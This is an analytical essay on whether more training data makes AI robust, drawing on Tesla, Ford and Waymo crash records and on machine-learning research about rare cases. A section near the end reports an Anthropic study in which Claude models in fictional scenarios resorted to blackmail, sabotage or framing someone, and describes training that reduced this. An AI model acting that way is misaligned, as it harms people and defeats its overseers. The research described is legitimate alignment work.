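We also don't know how Tesla reduced the false braking. A network that had become better at recognizing shadows could brake less often without cause and more reliably for trailers. A higher threshold for braking would also have satisfied the owners who complained, but it would have made a missed trailer more likely. The Warrenton crash happened 16 months after the second update. No public evidence connects the crash to the update, and checking for a connection would require Tesla's rates of both false braking and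 missed obstacles.

Sensor changes partly explain why these crashes recurred. Each change forced Tesla to set its thresholds again, and the complaints after mid-2021 show that new thresholds can work badly at first. Removing radar also meant losing a measurement that does not depend on what a trailer looks like. But old video remained available for training, so new hardware does not explain why a later network would still lack examples of crossing trailers.

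Much of the work that followed these crashes focused on drivers. NTSB attributed the Williston crash to the truck driver's failure to yield and to Brown's inattention, and named Autopilot's design as a contributing factor because the design let him stop paying attention for so long. The car had detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds during 37 minutes on Autopilot. Tesla responded with stricter warnings in 2016 and again in 2023. These changes were reasonable, since an attentive driver would probably have prevented all three trailer crashes, but they did not improve the car's perception.

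### Ford's crashes into stopped cars

Two crashes in early 2024 allow a comparison between Tesla and Ford, which relies less on the fleet-learning argument. Both involved a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises and, on approved highways, lets the driver take both hands off the wheel. In San Antonio on 24 February, one hit a stationary Honda at about 75 mph and killed the Honda's driver. In Philadelphia on 3 March, another hit two stopped cars at about 72 mph and killed the drivers of both. In each crash, neither the Ford nor its driver braked.

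Ford's system had equipment that the Warrenton Tesla lacked, including five radars in addition to its forward camera. It also used a camera to track where drivers were looking. But a brief glance at the road reset the distraction timer, and the system could not distinguish a driver watching the road from one looking at a phone held up in the same line of sight.

NTSB also found that the cruise control is programmed not to slow, above 65 mph, for a vehicle that its sensors have detected but never observed moving. Ford told investigators that it chose this rule because of false alarms. A car's stopping distance grows with the square of its speed, so at 75 mph the software has to start braking nearly three times as far away as at 45 mph. At that range it is more likely to mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car.

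The automatic emergency braking had no such speed limit, but it needed high confidence from the camera and radar together. Ford said it did not expect the current generation of these systems to reach that confidence in conditions like those of the two crashes, which happened at night and at highway speed. For San Antonio, NTSB listed the driver's distraction first, then the car's inability to detect and respond to the stationary vehicle as a contributing cause.

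The Ford crashes make it more plausible that braking thresholds played a part in Tesla's. Ford uses different software, more sensors and a camera on the driver, yet its cars had a similar kind of crash, for a reason the company could state openly. The crashes also weaken Tesla's claim to a special advantage. If data from millions of cars had already trained Autopilot to handle large objects standing across or in its lane, Tesla's record should by now be clearly better than Ford's. It may be, but nobody can tell from the public figures, because carmakers learn of crashes in different ways and report them unevenly, and two crashes without a mileage figure don't give a rate for BlueCruise.

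While the 65 mph rule was in place, more recordings of stopped cars would not have changed how Ford's cruise control behaved in either crash. But if more data had produced a network that made far fewer mistakes about distant bridges and signs, Ford could have removed the rule without making its cars brake unnecessarily.

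## Tesla's record after ten billion supervised miles

In January 2026 Musk wrote that safe unsupervised driving needs "roughly 10 billion miles of training data" because "reality has a super long tail of complexity", according to Teslarati's *Tesla's Elon Musk*. By then, Tesla owners had driven a little over 7 billion miles with FSD (Supervised). They passed 10 billion in May and reached about 17 billion by November, so we can compare his estimate with what happened.

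Electrek's *Tesla reaches 10 billion FSD miles* calls the figure a moved goalpost, because Musk's 2016 plan gave 6 billion. The comparison is slightly unfair, since the 2016 figure was a guess about worldwide regulatory approval and the newer one is an amount of training data. But the older guess was no more accurate. At about 6.5 billion miles, Tesla's *Article 39*, a dossier supporting its application for European approval, listed only eight countries and territories where customers could use even the supervised version.

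There is also no obvious reason why the software should become safe at either number. With a scaling exponent of 0.4 and no error floor, going from 6 billion to 10 billion miles would cut errors by about 18%, and going from 10 billion to 17.1 billion would cut them by another 19%.

By May, Musk had postponed unsupervised driving in customers' cars until at least the last quarter of 2026, and customers still had to supervise in early December. Tesla doesn't seem to have announced a new mileage threshold. Kothari reports that the targets in Musk's pay package are based on products rather than miles, including 1 million robotaxis in operation and 10 million FSD subscriptions.

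### Driverless miles and crashes

Tesla began removing safety monitors from its robotaxis before it reached 10 billion supervised miles. The robotaxi service, which uses a modified version of FSD, started in June 2025 with 10 to 12 cars and a monitor in each. The removals began on 22 January 2026, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter by the Tesla critic Brad Munchen. In March, Electrek reported that only one car at a time was running without a monitor, in a small part of Austin.

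Tesla's driverless mileage then grew rapidly. The company reported more than 380,000 driverless miles by 22 July (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*) and a million by 3 September (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*). The total was nearly 2 million at the end of September. The best week so far, in October, added 558,000 miles (Lambert, 2026, *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*). By December the robotaxi fleet had more than 1,300 vehicles, most of them in Texas and Florida. Some are Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals.

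The 10 million robotaxi miles that Tesla announced on 2 December may include miles with a monitor. DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026), an automatically generated summary of Tesla's first robotaxi safety report, gives 4.99 million kilometres (3.1 million miles) up to 18 October. To reach 10 million driverless miles by 2 December, the cars would then have had to average almost 1.1 million a week, about twice the best week in October.

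Motorhead counts 24 driverless crashes in NHTSA's records up to the end of September, or about one per 83,000 miles, plus 19 in cars with monitors. Six of the driverless crashes happened in May and June, before Elluswamy told investors in July that the cars had had "zero notable incidents". By "notable", he must have meant something narrower than a crash Tesla has to report.

Tesla's driverless cars have had too few crashes to show a trend in either direction. Motorhead describes the record as worsening because crashes rose from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September, but mileage rose faster. The cars had covered roughly half a million miles by the end of July and drove about 1.5 million more in the next two months, so the rate fell from one crash per 55,000 miles to one per 100,000. If the true rate had been constant, there would still have been about a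 12% chance of an apparent improvement at least this large.

These crashes are also hard to compare with human driving. Many may be minor bumps, and Tesla cites an NHTSA estimate that people never report 60% of their damage-only crashes to the police. Injuries are a better basis. According to DoNews, Tesla reported no injuries or airbag deployments, while human drivers would have had nine injury crashes and four airbag deployments over the same distance. Motorhead's tally does include a driverless crash in August or September that sent someone to hospital. Even with that crash included, one is far fewer than nine, and chance alone would rarely explain the difference. However, the comparison may favor Tesla because its service doesn't run between midnight and six in the morning, and a human average for all hours would include those more dangerous hours.

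Remote operators were driving in five of the 43 robotaxi crashes. In four of these, the car had stopped or couldn't proceed on its own before the operator took control. Motorhead found no crash with a remote driver in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and another robotaxi company, Zoox. This fits Waymo's argument that driverless service exposes problems that a person in the car would have quietly resolved. Lambert (2026) reports in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* that NHTSA is also considering a petition that accuses Tesla's robotaxis of speeding in active school zones. School zones are so common that a shortage of recordings is an unlikely cause if the petition is right.

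The driverless record is still too short to test the claim about rare situations. A hazard that occurs once in 100 million miles has only a 3% chance of appearing in 3.1 million miles.

### Testing Tesla's figures for FSD (Supervised)

Supervised driving offers far more miles. In May, Tesla reported one major collision per 5.3 million miles with FSD engaged, compared with one per 660,000 miles for the average American driver, which makes FSD look eight times safer. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* reports the same rate in February, based on 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles in the United States and Canada. With 830 collisions, random variation is only about 7% either way, so almost all the uncertainty comes from the comparison with the average driver.

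Tesla's two rates count different things. A major collision in a Tesla is mainly one that sets off an airbag or another device that fires only once. For the American average, Tesla uses a federal sample of crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle needed towing, and counts every vehicle involved, including any that drove away. Koopman points out in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that a car can need towing even if no airbag has fired.

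Tesla counts a crash as an FSD crash only if FSD was on during the last five seconds before impact, whereas NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. If a driver takes over six seconds before impact and still crashes, Tesla doesn't count it as an FSD crash, and it makes manual driving look worse.

The cars also differ, because the average American car is more than 12 years old and often lacks automatic emergency braking. Koopman therefore prefers to compare FSD with manually driven Teslas that have the same safety features switched on. In Tesla's November 2025 figures, FSD went 8.9 million highway miles between major collisions and those manually driven cars went 5 million, a ratio of only 1.8.

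Tesla's European dossier gives this narrower comparison by road type in North America. FSD had 69% fewer major collisions than manually driven Teslas on arterial roads, 50% fewer on urban collector roads and 40% fewer on local streets. On highways the reduction was 44.7%, according to EVwire. Manually driven Teslas therefore had major collisions 1.7 to 3.2 times as often as FSD, which is far less than eight times but still a large benefit if FSD caused it.

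Comparing each type of road separately removes most of the distortion from FSD's heavy highway use. It doesn't remove differences in weather, traffic or time of day, which Tesla says it can't yet control for across the fleet. These differences alone could make FSD look much safer than human drivers. For example, a tenth of the miles that people drive by hand might be in glare, heavy rain or confusing roadworks, with ten times the crash rate of their other miles. If owners never used FSD in those conditions, its crash rate would be 47% lower even if it were no safer than a person. Tesla describes its results as associations, not estimates of cause and effect.

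Tesla credits its low collision rates to a combination of the software, the driver's ability to take over and the checks on whether the driver is paying attention, so the rates don't measure the software alone. For example, one version of the software might cause ten major collisions in 5 million miles if unsupervised, and drivers might prevent nine of them. If a new version would cause only five, but drivers have relaxed and now prevent four, the published rate stays the same although the software is twice as good. Stricter monitoring of drivers could also improve the rate without any change in what the cameras and networks detect.

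Comparing FSD with earlier versions of FSD on the same kinds of road would give better evidence of learning. The dossier reports year-over-year improvement on every comparison except highways, but newer owners and newer cars could account for some of it. The overall rate was the same in May as in February, though owners drove nearly 2 billion more miles in between.

The software may still have improved even though the average stayed flat, because the share of city driving grew. Motorhead notes that it rose from 36% of FSD miles in Tesla's November 2025 report to 42% in its October 2026 report. Tesla's figures imply roughly one major collision per 2.5 million miles off the highway. If the rates on and off the highway had stayed constant, the shift toward city driving alone would have raised the overall collision rate by about 8%.

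Motorhead also reports that crashes in which airbags deployed in Teslas using driver assistance rose to 950 in the first nine months of 2026, about 2.7 times the number a year earlier. The crash rate per mile may not have risen, because FSD miles per day doubled between January and late April 2026 alone.

Lane changes are some of the best evidence that FSD helps. Tesla reports 99% fewer minor collisions during highway lane changes with FSD than with manual driving, a difference probably too large to be explained by easier conditions alone. But the fleet makes hundreds of millions of lane changes, so this result supports the claim that Tesla's method works for common manoeuvres, where the data engine should work best because it has plenty of examples.

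None of these rates can show much about rare hazards. If FSD always had a major collision in one situation that occurs once in a billion miles, that would add only four or five collisions to the 830. Even if Tesla fixed the fault completely, nobody would see the improvement in the average. Tesla's European tests are even less informative. Its engineers drove 793,000 miles without a collision that Tesla attributed to FSD, but software that caused one every 265,000 miles on average would still have a 5% chance of driving that far without causing any.

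Koopman concludes that Tesla's figures are useless for judging FSD's practical safety. That seems too strong for lane changes, and the fall in collisions on arterial roads is also large. FSD and an attentive driver together probably crash less often than the driver alone in at least some ordinary conditions. The size of the benefit is uncertain, and the figures don't show how well the software would drive by itself.

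### Waymo's driverless record

Waymo's figures don't depend on a supervising driver's interventions. Lambert reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026. That is less than a sixtieth of the distance Tesla owners have driven with FSD. Waymo had over 2,500 driverless cars in March, roughly one for every thousand Teslas that have used FSD.

Over 127 million miles, Waymo's cars had 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers and 80% fewer crashes with any injury, according to Fortune (2026). Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) reports that Waymo put the reduction in serious crashes at 95% in September 2026. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) gives 68% fewer crashes overall and a worse result in Austin. The 68% figure covers all crashes,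 so it can differ from the figures for serious crashes without contradicting them. Koopman, who usually criticizes the industry's statistics, calls Waymo's human benchmark "much more nuanced" than Tesla's.

Waymo's 271 million miles are still too few to estimate its fatality rate with any precision. Human drivers have about one fatal crash per 100 million miles, and at that rate Waymo would have had fewer than three.

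Even so, Waymo's experience is strong evidence that safe driverless service doesn't generally require 10 billion miles. Waymo began driving without anyone at the wheel on a large scale after tens of millions of test miles. It operates in a limited number of cities, whereas Musk's threshold was for a car that can drive almost anywhere, but Tesla's driverless service is also limited to a few cities.

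Tesla and Waymo differ in so many ways that their safety records can't show how much of the gap comes from data, and they don't establish that fleet data has little value. Waymo also uses lidar and radar, detailed maps, remote assistance, large-scale simulation and cars that its own staff maintain. Any of these could make up for having fewer recordings. In Waymo's STELLAR study, for instance, a network with lidar alone scored almost as high as one that also had cameras, so the company may need less camera data to measure where things are.

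Tesla and Waymo can be compared a little more closely in Austin, where both companies drive. Tesla's cars covered 438,000 driverless miles in the city in one October week, slightly more than Waymo's weekly average of 406,000 in the spring. But even on the same streets, a difference in crashes would reflect the two whole systems, not just their data. To isolate the effect of data, Tesla would have to train the same network on a tenth of its recordings, half of them and all of them, and test each version on the same rare hazards. It could do this with the cars and sensors it already has.

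### Crashes in glare, fog and dust

NHTSA is investigating FSD crashes in poor visibility, a problem that more recordings may not be able to solve. The agency opened the investigation in October 2024 after four crashes. By March 2026 it had identified nine, including one that killed a person and another that injured someone, and it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis. The analysis covers about 3.2 million cars and is the last stage before NHTSA either closes a case or seeks a recall, according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026).

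The suspected defect is in a separate part of the software, which is supposed to recognize when the cameras are impaired and warn the driver. In these crashes it did so at the last moment or not at all. Tesla introduced this part in mid-2021, when the company began to rely on cameras alone.

NHTSA found more crashes in similar conditions when it reviewed Tesla's answers. In each, FSD either lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Vehicles ahead are among the most common objects driving software encounters, unlike a trailer across the road. Glare is common too, so a fleet that drives 38 million miles a day must encounter the two together constantly.

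Tesla thinks its later update to the warning software might have affected three of the crashes, but the update would not necessarily have prevented them. A warning may come too late, or the driver may not react. In the other six, the updated software might have missed the impairment again, or something else might have caused the crash. The published summary doesn't give Tesla's reasoning for each crash.

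(The June 2026 crash in Katy, Texas, is not further evidence of a perception failure, because the NTSB found that the driver had overridden the system.)

In July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 detailed requests, several of which could help explain the failures. One was for the emails, tests and data behind an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras. The document's contents are not public. Its title suggests that radar helped in some cases, but doesn't show how many, or whether Tesla's newer software could handle them with cameras.

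NHTSA also asked what Tesla means by "regressions", a term that appears often in the company's internal measurements. In software engineering, a regression is usually something that worked in an earlier version and fails in a newer one. The agency also requested comparisons between versions, including tests in poor visibility from before and after Tesla dropped radar. If Tesla ran the same glare and fog scenes through both systems, the results could show how much performance it lost by dropping radar and whether later training restored it.

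NHTSA also asked which cars and versions have "direct photon counting" and whether it would have helped in each crash. Tesla said in April 2025 that this feature had eliminated the effect of glare on its cameras. The term appears to mean that the network uses the sensor's raw light measurements instead of a processed picture. Processing squeezes a wide range of brightness into a smaller one, so a dark car near a low sun can vanish from the picture even though the sensor recorded a difference in brightness.

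Tesla had to reply by 12 August. The investigation was still under way on 5 December, according to the AI-generated article *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026). Neither Tesla's full answers nor a finding from NHTSA appears to be public.

### Missing examples and missing sensor information

A network can miss a car in glare for two reasons. The camera may have recorded enough detail to reveal the car, but the network hasn't learned to recognize it, which more well-labeled examples can fix. Or the glare may have wiped out the relevant part of the image, in which case more examples won't recover it.

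Statistics gives a lower limit for the error. If a car is present half the time, and x stands for everything the camera records, the best possible network makes mistakes at the rate

lowest error = ½ × sum over all x of min(P(x | car), P(x | no car))

Here P(x | car) is the probability of recording x when a car is there. Training data helps the network learn these probabilities, but it can't reduce the overlap between them. If a fifth of recordings are completely white whether or not a car is there, and the rest are perfectly clear, the lowest possible error is 10%, because the network has to guess on the white recordings and gets half of them wrong. In the scaling law, that 10% is part of the floor E.

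A second sensor can lower the limit. If radar detects the car in nine in ten of the white recordings and never raises a false alarm, the lowest error falls from 10% to 1%. Real radar raises false alarms, which was one reason Tesla struggled with it. Musk has also argued that conflicting sensors confuse the software. But a system that can learn when each sensor is reliable has more information than one with cameras alone, and that information helps most when the cameras fail.

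Fog is less clear-cut because it removes contrast gradually. If 5% of an object's contrast remains at 100 metres, about 22% remains at 50 metres and only 0.25% at 200. A better network might learn to detect a car from its faint edges at 100 metres, but at 200 metres the camera's electrical noise may hide those edges. More recordings of fog would then extend the range at which the network detects cars, but the gains would shrink as that range approached the camera's limit.

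A car with only cameras can still be safe in fog if its software can estimate how far the cameras see and adjust its speed to match. Braking at 6 metres per second squared, a car that can see 40 metres ahead can stop for a stationary object from 49 mph but not from 65 mph. 试驾备忘录 reports that version 15 of FSD, released in November 2026, adjusts its speed more carefully in bad weather. This could prevent crashes without improving detection, but only if the software first recognizes that visibility is poor.

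Fleet data could teach that recognition. Tesla's cars must encounter a lot of fog, glare and dust, and engineers can label an image as unclear without knowing what it hides. So inadequate training data may explain why the warning software failed, even if missing sensor information explains why FSD didn't detect the vehicle ahead. Warnings also involve a trade-off, since drivers dislike false ones. In 2024 Tesla changed its alert for degraded FSD from red to yellow and removed the chime, and NHTSA has asked why.

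Engineers could often tell the two causes apart by examining the raw recording from just before a crash. If a person or a much larger network can find the other vehicle in it, the information was there and better training might have helped. If neither can, but radar on a test car in the same conditions can, the sensors were the limit. NHTSA has asked for the maximum distance at which Tesla's sensors can detect objects in clear weather, fog, smoke and glare, which could help show when the sensors are the limit. Photon counting may reveal a third cause, in which the camera captured the information but Tesla's image processing discarded it.

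The public evidence doesn't settle which of these causes applies to the crashes, but it does suggest that the choice of sensors was more than a question of data. According to 快科技, Tesla's engineers had warned that rain and sunlight could blind the cameras, and Musk overruled them. He later acknowledged in a private message that cameras combined with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said no satisfactory radar was available at the time.

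## What this implies for the argument that more data makes AI robust

The claim that more data makes AI robust can mean at least three things. The first is that a system that learns from enough ordinary experience will pick up the rare cases along the way. Musk's threshold of 10 billion miles is an example. The second is that wide use reveals a system's failures, and engineers collect more examples of them and retrain it, as Tesla does with its data engine. The third is that a network already trained on a huge amount of other material, such as captioned pictures from the web, may recognize a mattress in the road because it learned about mattresses from that material.

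Tesla's record is mainly evidence about selection. Selection worked when failures were frequent and obvious, as with false braking, but crashes into crossing trailers recurred, partly because Tesla apparently hadn't tried to prevent them. The evidence on volume is mostly discouraging, since nothing obvious changed at 10 billion miles and errors in several driving studies levelled off. The record provides little evidence on breadth because Tesla appears to have published no comparison of networks trained with and without other material. The best evidence on breadth comes from general image recognition.

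### What broad training did for image recognition

Researchers used to train most image networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and the networks became unreliable when the source or style of the pictures changed. One standard network made five times as many mistakes on seven other collections as on ImageNet's own test photographs. OpenAI then trained a network called CLIP on 400 million pictures from the web and their accompanying text. CLIP reduced the gap in accuracy between familiar and unfamiliar pictures by up to 75%, according to *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021).

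*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) reports that networks trained on the same images were about equally robust whether they learned from captions or category labels. The images therefore seem to have mattered more than the text.

Extra training on one collection can cancel the benefit. When OpenAI fitted a classifier on top of CLIP to ImageNet's photographs, accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy on the other collections fell slightly. *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML* (2026) reports a similar problem with tables of records. On several of its eight datasets, more training data made neural networks better in familiar conditions but worse in changed ones when the researchers used familiar data to choose which version of a network to keep. Tesla could have the same problem if its triggers supply both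 the training clips and the tests.

CLIP's developers thought the underlying problem remained unsolved, and called it "a naive assumption" that a large enough training set would make all future data familiar. CLIP recognized only 88% of handwritten digits, fewer than a very simple program, because its training data contained almost no similar images. Its estimates of the distance to the nearest car in a photo could also be close to random.

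Later tests are more favourable. Many older robustness tests added blur or noise to photographs. Web pictures already contain both, so networks may have scored well because they had trained on similar images. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) designed six distortions that are very unusual on the web, such as rebuilding a photograph from tiles of other pictures, and compared 58 networks with 19 people. The best networks roughly matched the best people on three distortions and clearly beat them on the other three. This is good evidence that broad training helps networks in conditions they haven't trained on.

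Training on targeted examples still helped a lot. One large network recognized 99.8% of the undistorted pictures but only 24.6% of those partly covered by stickers. After training on pictures with the same distortions, it recognized 67.4% of the stickered pictures. In the *LAION-C* experiment, people and networks also often failed on different pictures. If that holds on the road, a supervising driver should catch many of the software's misses, though probably fewer in glare and fog.

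*Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2025) found that going from 10 billion to 100 billion picture-text pairs from the web brought no significant gain on standard tests but did help with less common material. On a test of locating pictures from homes around the world, accuracy rose from 35.9% to 41.7% with the same amount of computing. This supports the volume argument, because rare material benefited most and the usual averages would have hidden the gain. But ten times the data removed only 9% of the errors on that test. The paper also found that common quality filters made the data less culturally diverse, so a company can lose rare cases when it filters its own data.

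Making the network larger doesn't reliably make it more robust. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) compared four sizes of one model that answers questions about images. Overlaying text on the image changed the smallest model's answer in 25% of cases and the larger models' answers in 39% to 49%, although accuracy on the original images generally rose with size.

### Breadth in driving and robotics

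In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, Mallak and Maalouf (2026) tested both the volume and breadth of training data in a driving simulator. They trained small networks on recordings from dry rural roads on summer days, then changed up to three conditions at once, such as the season, the weather or the time of day. Moving from the countryside to a town, or from day to night, reduced success by about 31%.

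Training on 14 recorded drives rather than five raised average success in unfamiliar conditions from 52.4% to 57.2%. When the networks instead received features from a larger network already trained on other images, success rose to between 84.0% and 88.5%, depending on the larger network used. Mallak and Maalouf also found that training on hard conditions, such as snow, could partly make up for having fewer drives.

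Breadth helped far more than volume here, but 14 drives are a tiny fraction of Tesla's collection. A network already trained on every season and many countries has less to gain from web pictures. The best pretrained network took about 2.4 seconds per decision, and a car at 65 mph travels 68 metres in that time. The fastest took about 40 milliseconds and still reached 84.0%, so speed does not rule the method out.

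Robots that handle objects have shown a similar benefit. In *SWAM* (2026), pretraining on video of people and robots raised the best success rate on hard tests from 34.56% to 59.60%.

The evidence that variety in driving data improves prediction is weaker than it first appears. *Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization* (2026) compares two networks, each trained on 63,000 driving scenarios. The network trained on a mixture of two datasets had 16.5% lower prediction error on the test than the one trained on a single dataset. But the test scenarios came from the same source as part of the mixture, so the gain may come from familiarity with that source. Training on the mixture also gave better results than training on 200,000 scenarios from the test's own source, but the larger training run became unstable, which makes that comparison less convincing.

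### How many examples a rare concept needs

The main case against relying on scale comes from Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*. They counted how often 4,029 concepts appeared in the training data of 34 image models and compared the counts with how well the models handled each concept. Performance followed roughly the formula

accuracy ≈ c + k × log₁₀(f)

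where f is the number of training examples that contain the concept. Each tenfold increase in examples therefore goes with the same number of extra points. If k were 10 points, raising accuracy from 50% to 80% would take 1,000 times as many examples. For a road hazard with 100 clips, that means 100,000 clips, and the FSD fleet would need about 700 years to encounter a once-in-100-million-mile hazard that often.

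The formula describes differences between concepts, though, and doesn't prove what would happen if engineers added examples of one. Rare concepts may also be harder to recognize or have worse captions. Udandarao and colleagues still found the pattern after removing the 50 million training pictures most similar to the tests, so similarity to the tests is an unlikely explanation.

The same concepts tended to be rare in different web collections, so another large download mostly adds more of what is already common. Putting more cars on the same roads probably has a similar effect. Models scored up to 20 points lower on 290 especially rare concepts than on ImageNet, though the gap was smaller for more capable models.

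Engineers can also change how often a network trains on rare examples without collecting more data. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) reports that repeating rare concepts more often improved performance on them even with half as much training, with almost no loss on common ones. This supports selecting data carefully over collecting more of it. However, *Better Retrieval, Not Better Binding* (2026) still found the logarithmic pattern in video, where performance rose with the logarithm of how often a combination of verb and noun had appeared in training.

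Rare combinations would matter less if networks could handle them after learning their parts from common examples. In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested CLIP models on pictures whose combination of objects never occurred in training. Given a caption, the models found the right picture about as often as they did for familiar combinations, provided each object was common enough individually.

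Performance depended on the geometric mean of the objects' frequencies in the training pictures. If one object appears in a million pictures and the other in 100, the mean is √(1,000,000 × 100) = 10,000. Adding 900 pictures of the rare object raises this mean as much as adding 9 million pictures of the common one. A fleet should therefore concentrate on collecting pictures of unusual objects and rely on the network to handle many of their combinations.

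Finding a picture that contains two objects is easier than working out how they relate, as a driver must when a person is holding a stop sign. Other studies did find that models perform worse on rare or new combinations. In *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025), CLIP's accuracy was 14 points lower for pairs of objects that rarely appeared together than for pairs that often did, after allowing for how common each object was. In the video study, one retrieval score fell from 24.3 for combinations in the training data to 14.9 for new ones.

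*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) separated the amount of data from its variety more cleanly. The researchers trained networks on simple images with two labelled attributes, such as shape and colour. When the training set contained only a few combinations, quadrupling the number of images still left accuracy 60% to 80% lower on new combinations. Adding combinations worked much better. Once training covered more than about 75% of them, accuracy on the rest exceeded 90% on most datasets. Pretrained networks began with an advantage but also needed varied combinations.

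By this standard, the crossing trailer example is less hopeless than it looked, because a year's encounters would include nearly all pairs of attribute values. But Uselis and colleagues varied only two labelled attributes at a time, so their result provides little evidence about failures that occur only when three attributes combine.

### Feldman's theorem

A fix for one rare case carries further if the network can apply it to others. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, worked out what happens when it can't. In his basic model, the data contain many kinds of case, most of them rare, and a network can't predict the right label for some kinds until it has trained on an example. A network memorizes an example if it gets the label right only because that example was in the training data. Feldman proved that, on average,

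error ≥ lowest possible error + τ × m

Here m is the number of kinds that appear exactly once in the training data and that the network still gets wrong. τ is the expected frequency of a kind that appears exactly once.

Feldman considers an example with 50,000 kinds of cases and 50,000 training examples. The frequency of each kind is proportional to 1/i, where i is its rank. About 17% of the examples are the only one of their kind, so the Good-Turing estimate gives the next case about a 17% chance of being a new kind. With ten equally common labels, a guess is wrong nine times in ten, so even the best network makes errors on about 15% of all new cases. A network that doesn't memorize single examples also has to guess on the kinds that appeared once, which adds about 7 points to its error.

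When the data contains only one example of a kind, nobody can tell in advance whether that kind will return fairly soon or practically never. Since the kinds that do return together make up a large share of future cases, the best strategy is to memorize all of these single examples. This includes some with wrong labels, as long as each label is more likely to be right than any alternative.

For a fleet, this means that training on a single strange recording can help, but the benefit may be very small. Suppose a hazard has occurred once in the FSD fleet's 17.1 billion miles. If τ were 0.47 divided by the number of miles, as in Feldman's example with miles in place of training examples, the hazard would return about once in 36 billion miles, or every two and a half years at the fleet's present pace. A company would need to fix very many such cases to make driving noticeably safer. Memorization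 also takes capacity, and Feldman shows that compressing a network can harm its performance more on rare groups than on common ones. A network small enough to run in a car may therefore be unable to retain all those cases.

The theorem concerns average error, and real networks can often infer a label from related examples. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) reports that later experiments with images and text support Feldman's account. But *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that networks can combine memorized rare examples to handle new cases, so memorizing one kind of case may help with others.

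Broad training can also reduce the number of examples needed to fix a gap. In *Nothing from Something* (2026), researchers trained networks on data without the number zero, then added between one and 1,024 examples that contained it. Accuracy on problems with zero rose quickly, and a network already trained on language needed fewer examples. If driving works the same way, a broadly trained network would learn more from each clip the fleet sends.

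### Training a language model on cases and on reasons

Anthropic has tested how far targeted training generalizes in its Claude language models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used fictional situations in which a model acting on its own could pursue its goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did something like this in 22% of cases. The team then trained versions of it on different datasets, measuring their size in tokens (words or parts of words).

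| Added training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour on the test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar situations in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar situations, with more reasoning about ethics and values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More data of that kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on situations similar to those in the test could nearly eliminate misbehaviour there, but it did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. The model trained on advice did better in the audits, even though its training conversations never put it in the dilemma. It also reached the same test result with about 1/28 as many tokens.

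The content of the advice mattered. The team had Claude rewrite each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should behave and why. Misbehaviour on the test was about 1% with this step and 19% without it. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

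Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching principles can work better than showing good behaviour alone. Their comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of reasons from the effect of variety, because the advice data differed from the test-like data in both its situations and its explanations. The best test-like data also contained ethical reasoning. But the experiment shows that a known failure can nearly disappear from a test while related failures remain.

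A car company could make the same mistake with trailers. Training on thousands of clips of white trailers might fix how the network handles white trailers but leave a broader weakness with large objects across the road. A recording of a driver braking doesn't show why the driver braked, so engineers can't copy Anthropic's method directly. They can give the network more to learn from each clip, for example by also training it to identify objects or predict what will happen next. Nobody has shown that this extra training would carry over to unfamiliar hazards as the advice data did to the audits.

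### Where the comparison with driving fails

Training can't make up for what a car's sensors fail to record. A language model has this problem less often because it usually receives the complete text of a request. Its developers can also test it more realistically because they can write test situations in text, the model's usual form of input, whereas simulated camera images may not match real ones. Anthropic generated tens of thousands of such text situations.

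In other respects, failures are easier to learn from in driving. A supervising driver can correct the software within seconds, and a serious crash leaves physical evidence and usually a police report. Even so, Tesla missed some crashes and mislaid the data from another. If a language model gives subtly wrong medical advice or leaves a hidden fault in a program, the person using it may not notice for months, or ever, and until someone does, engineers can't collect more examples of the failure. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations the tests don't cover.

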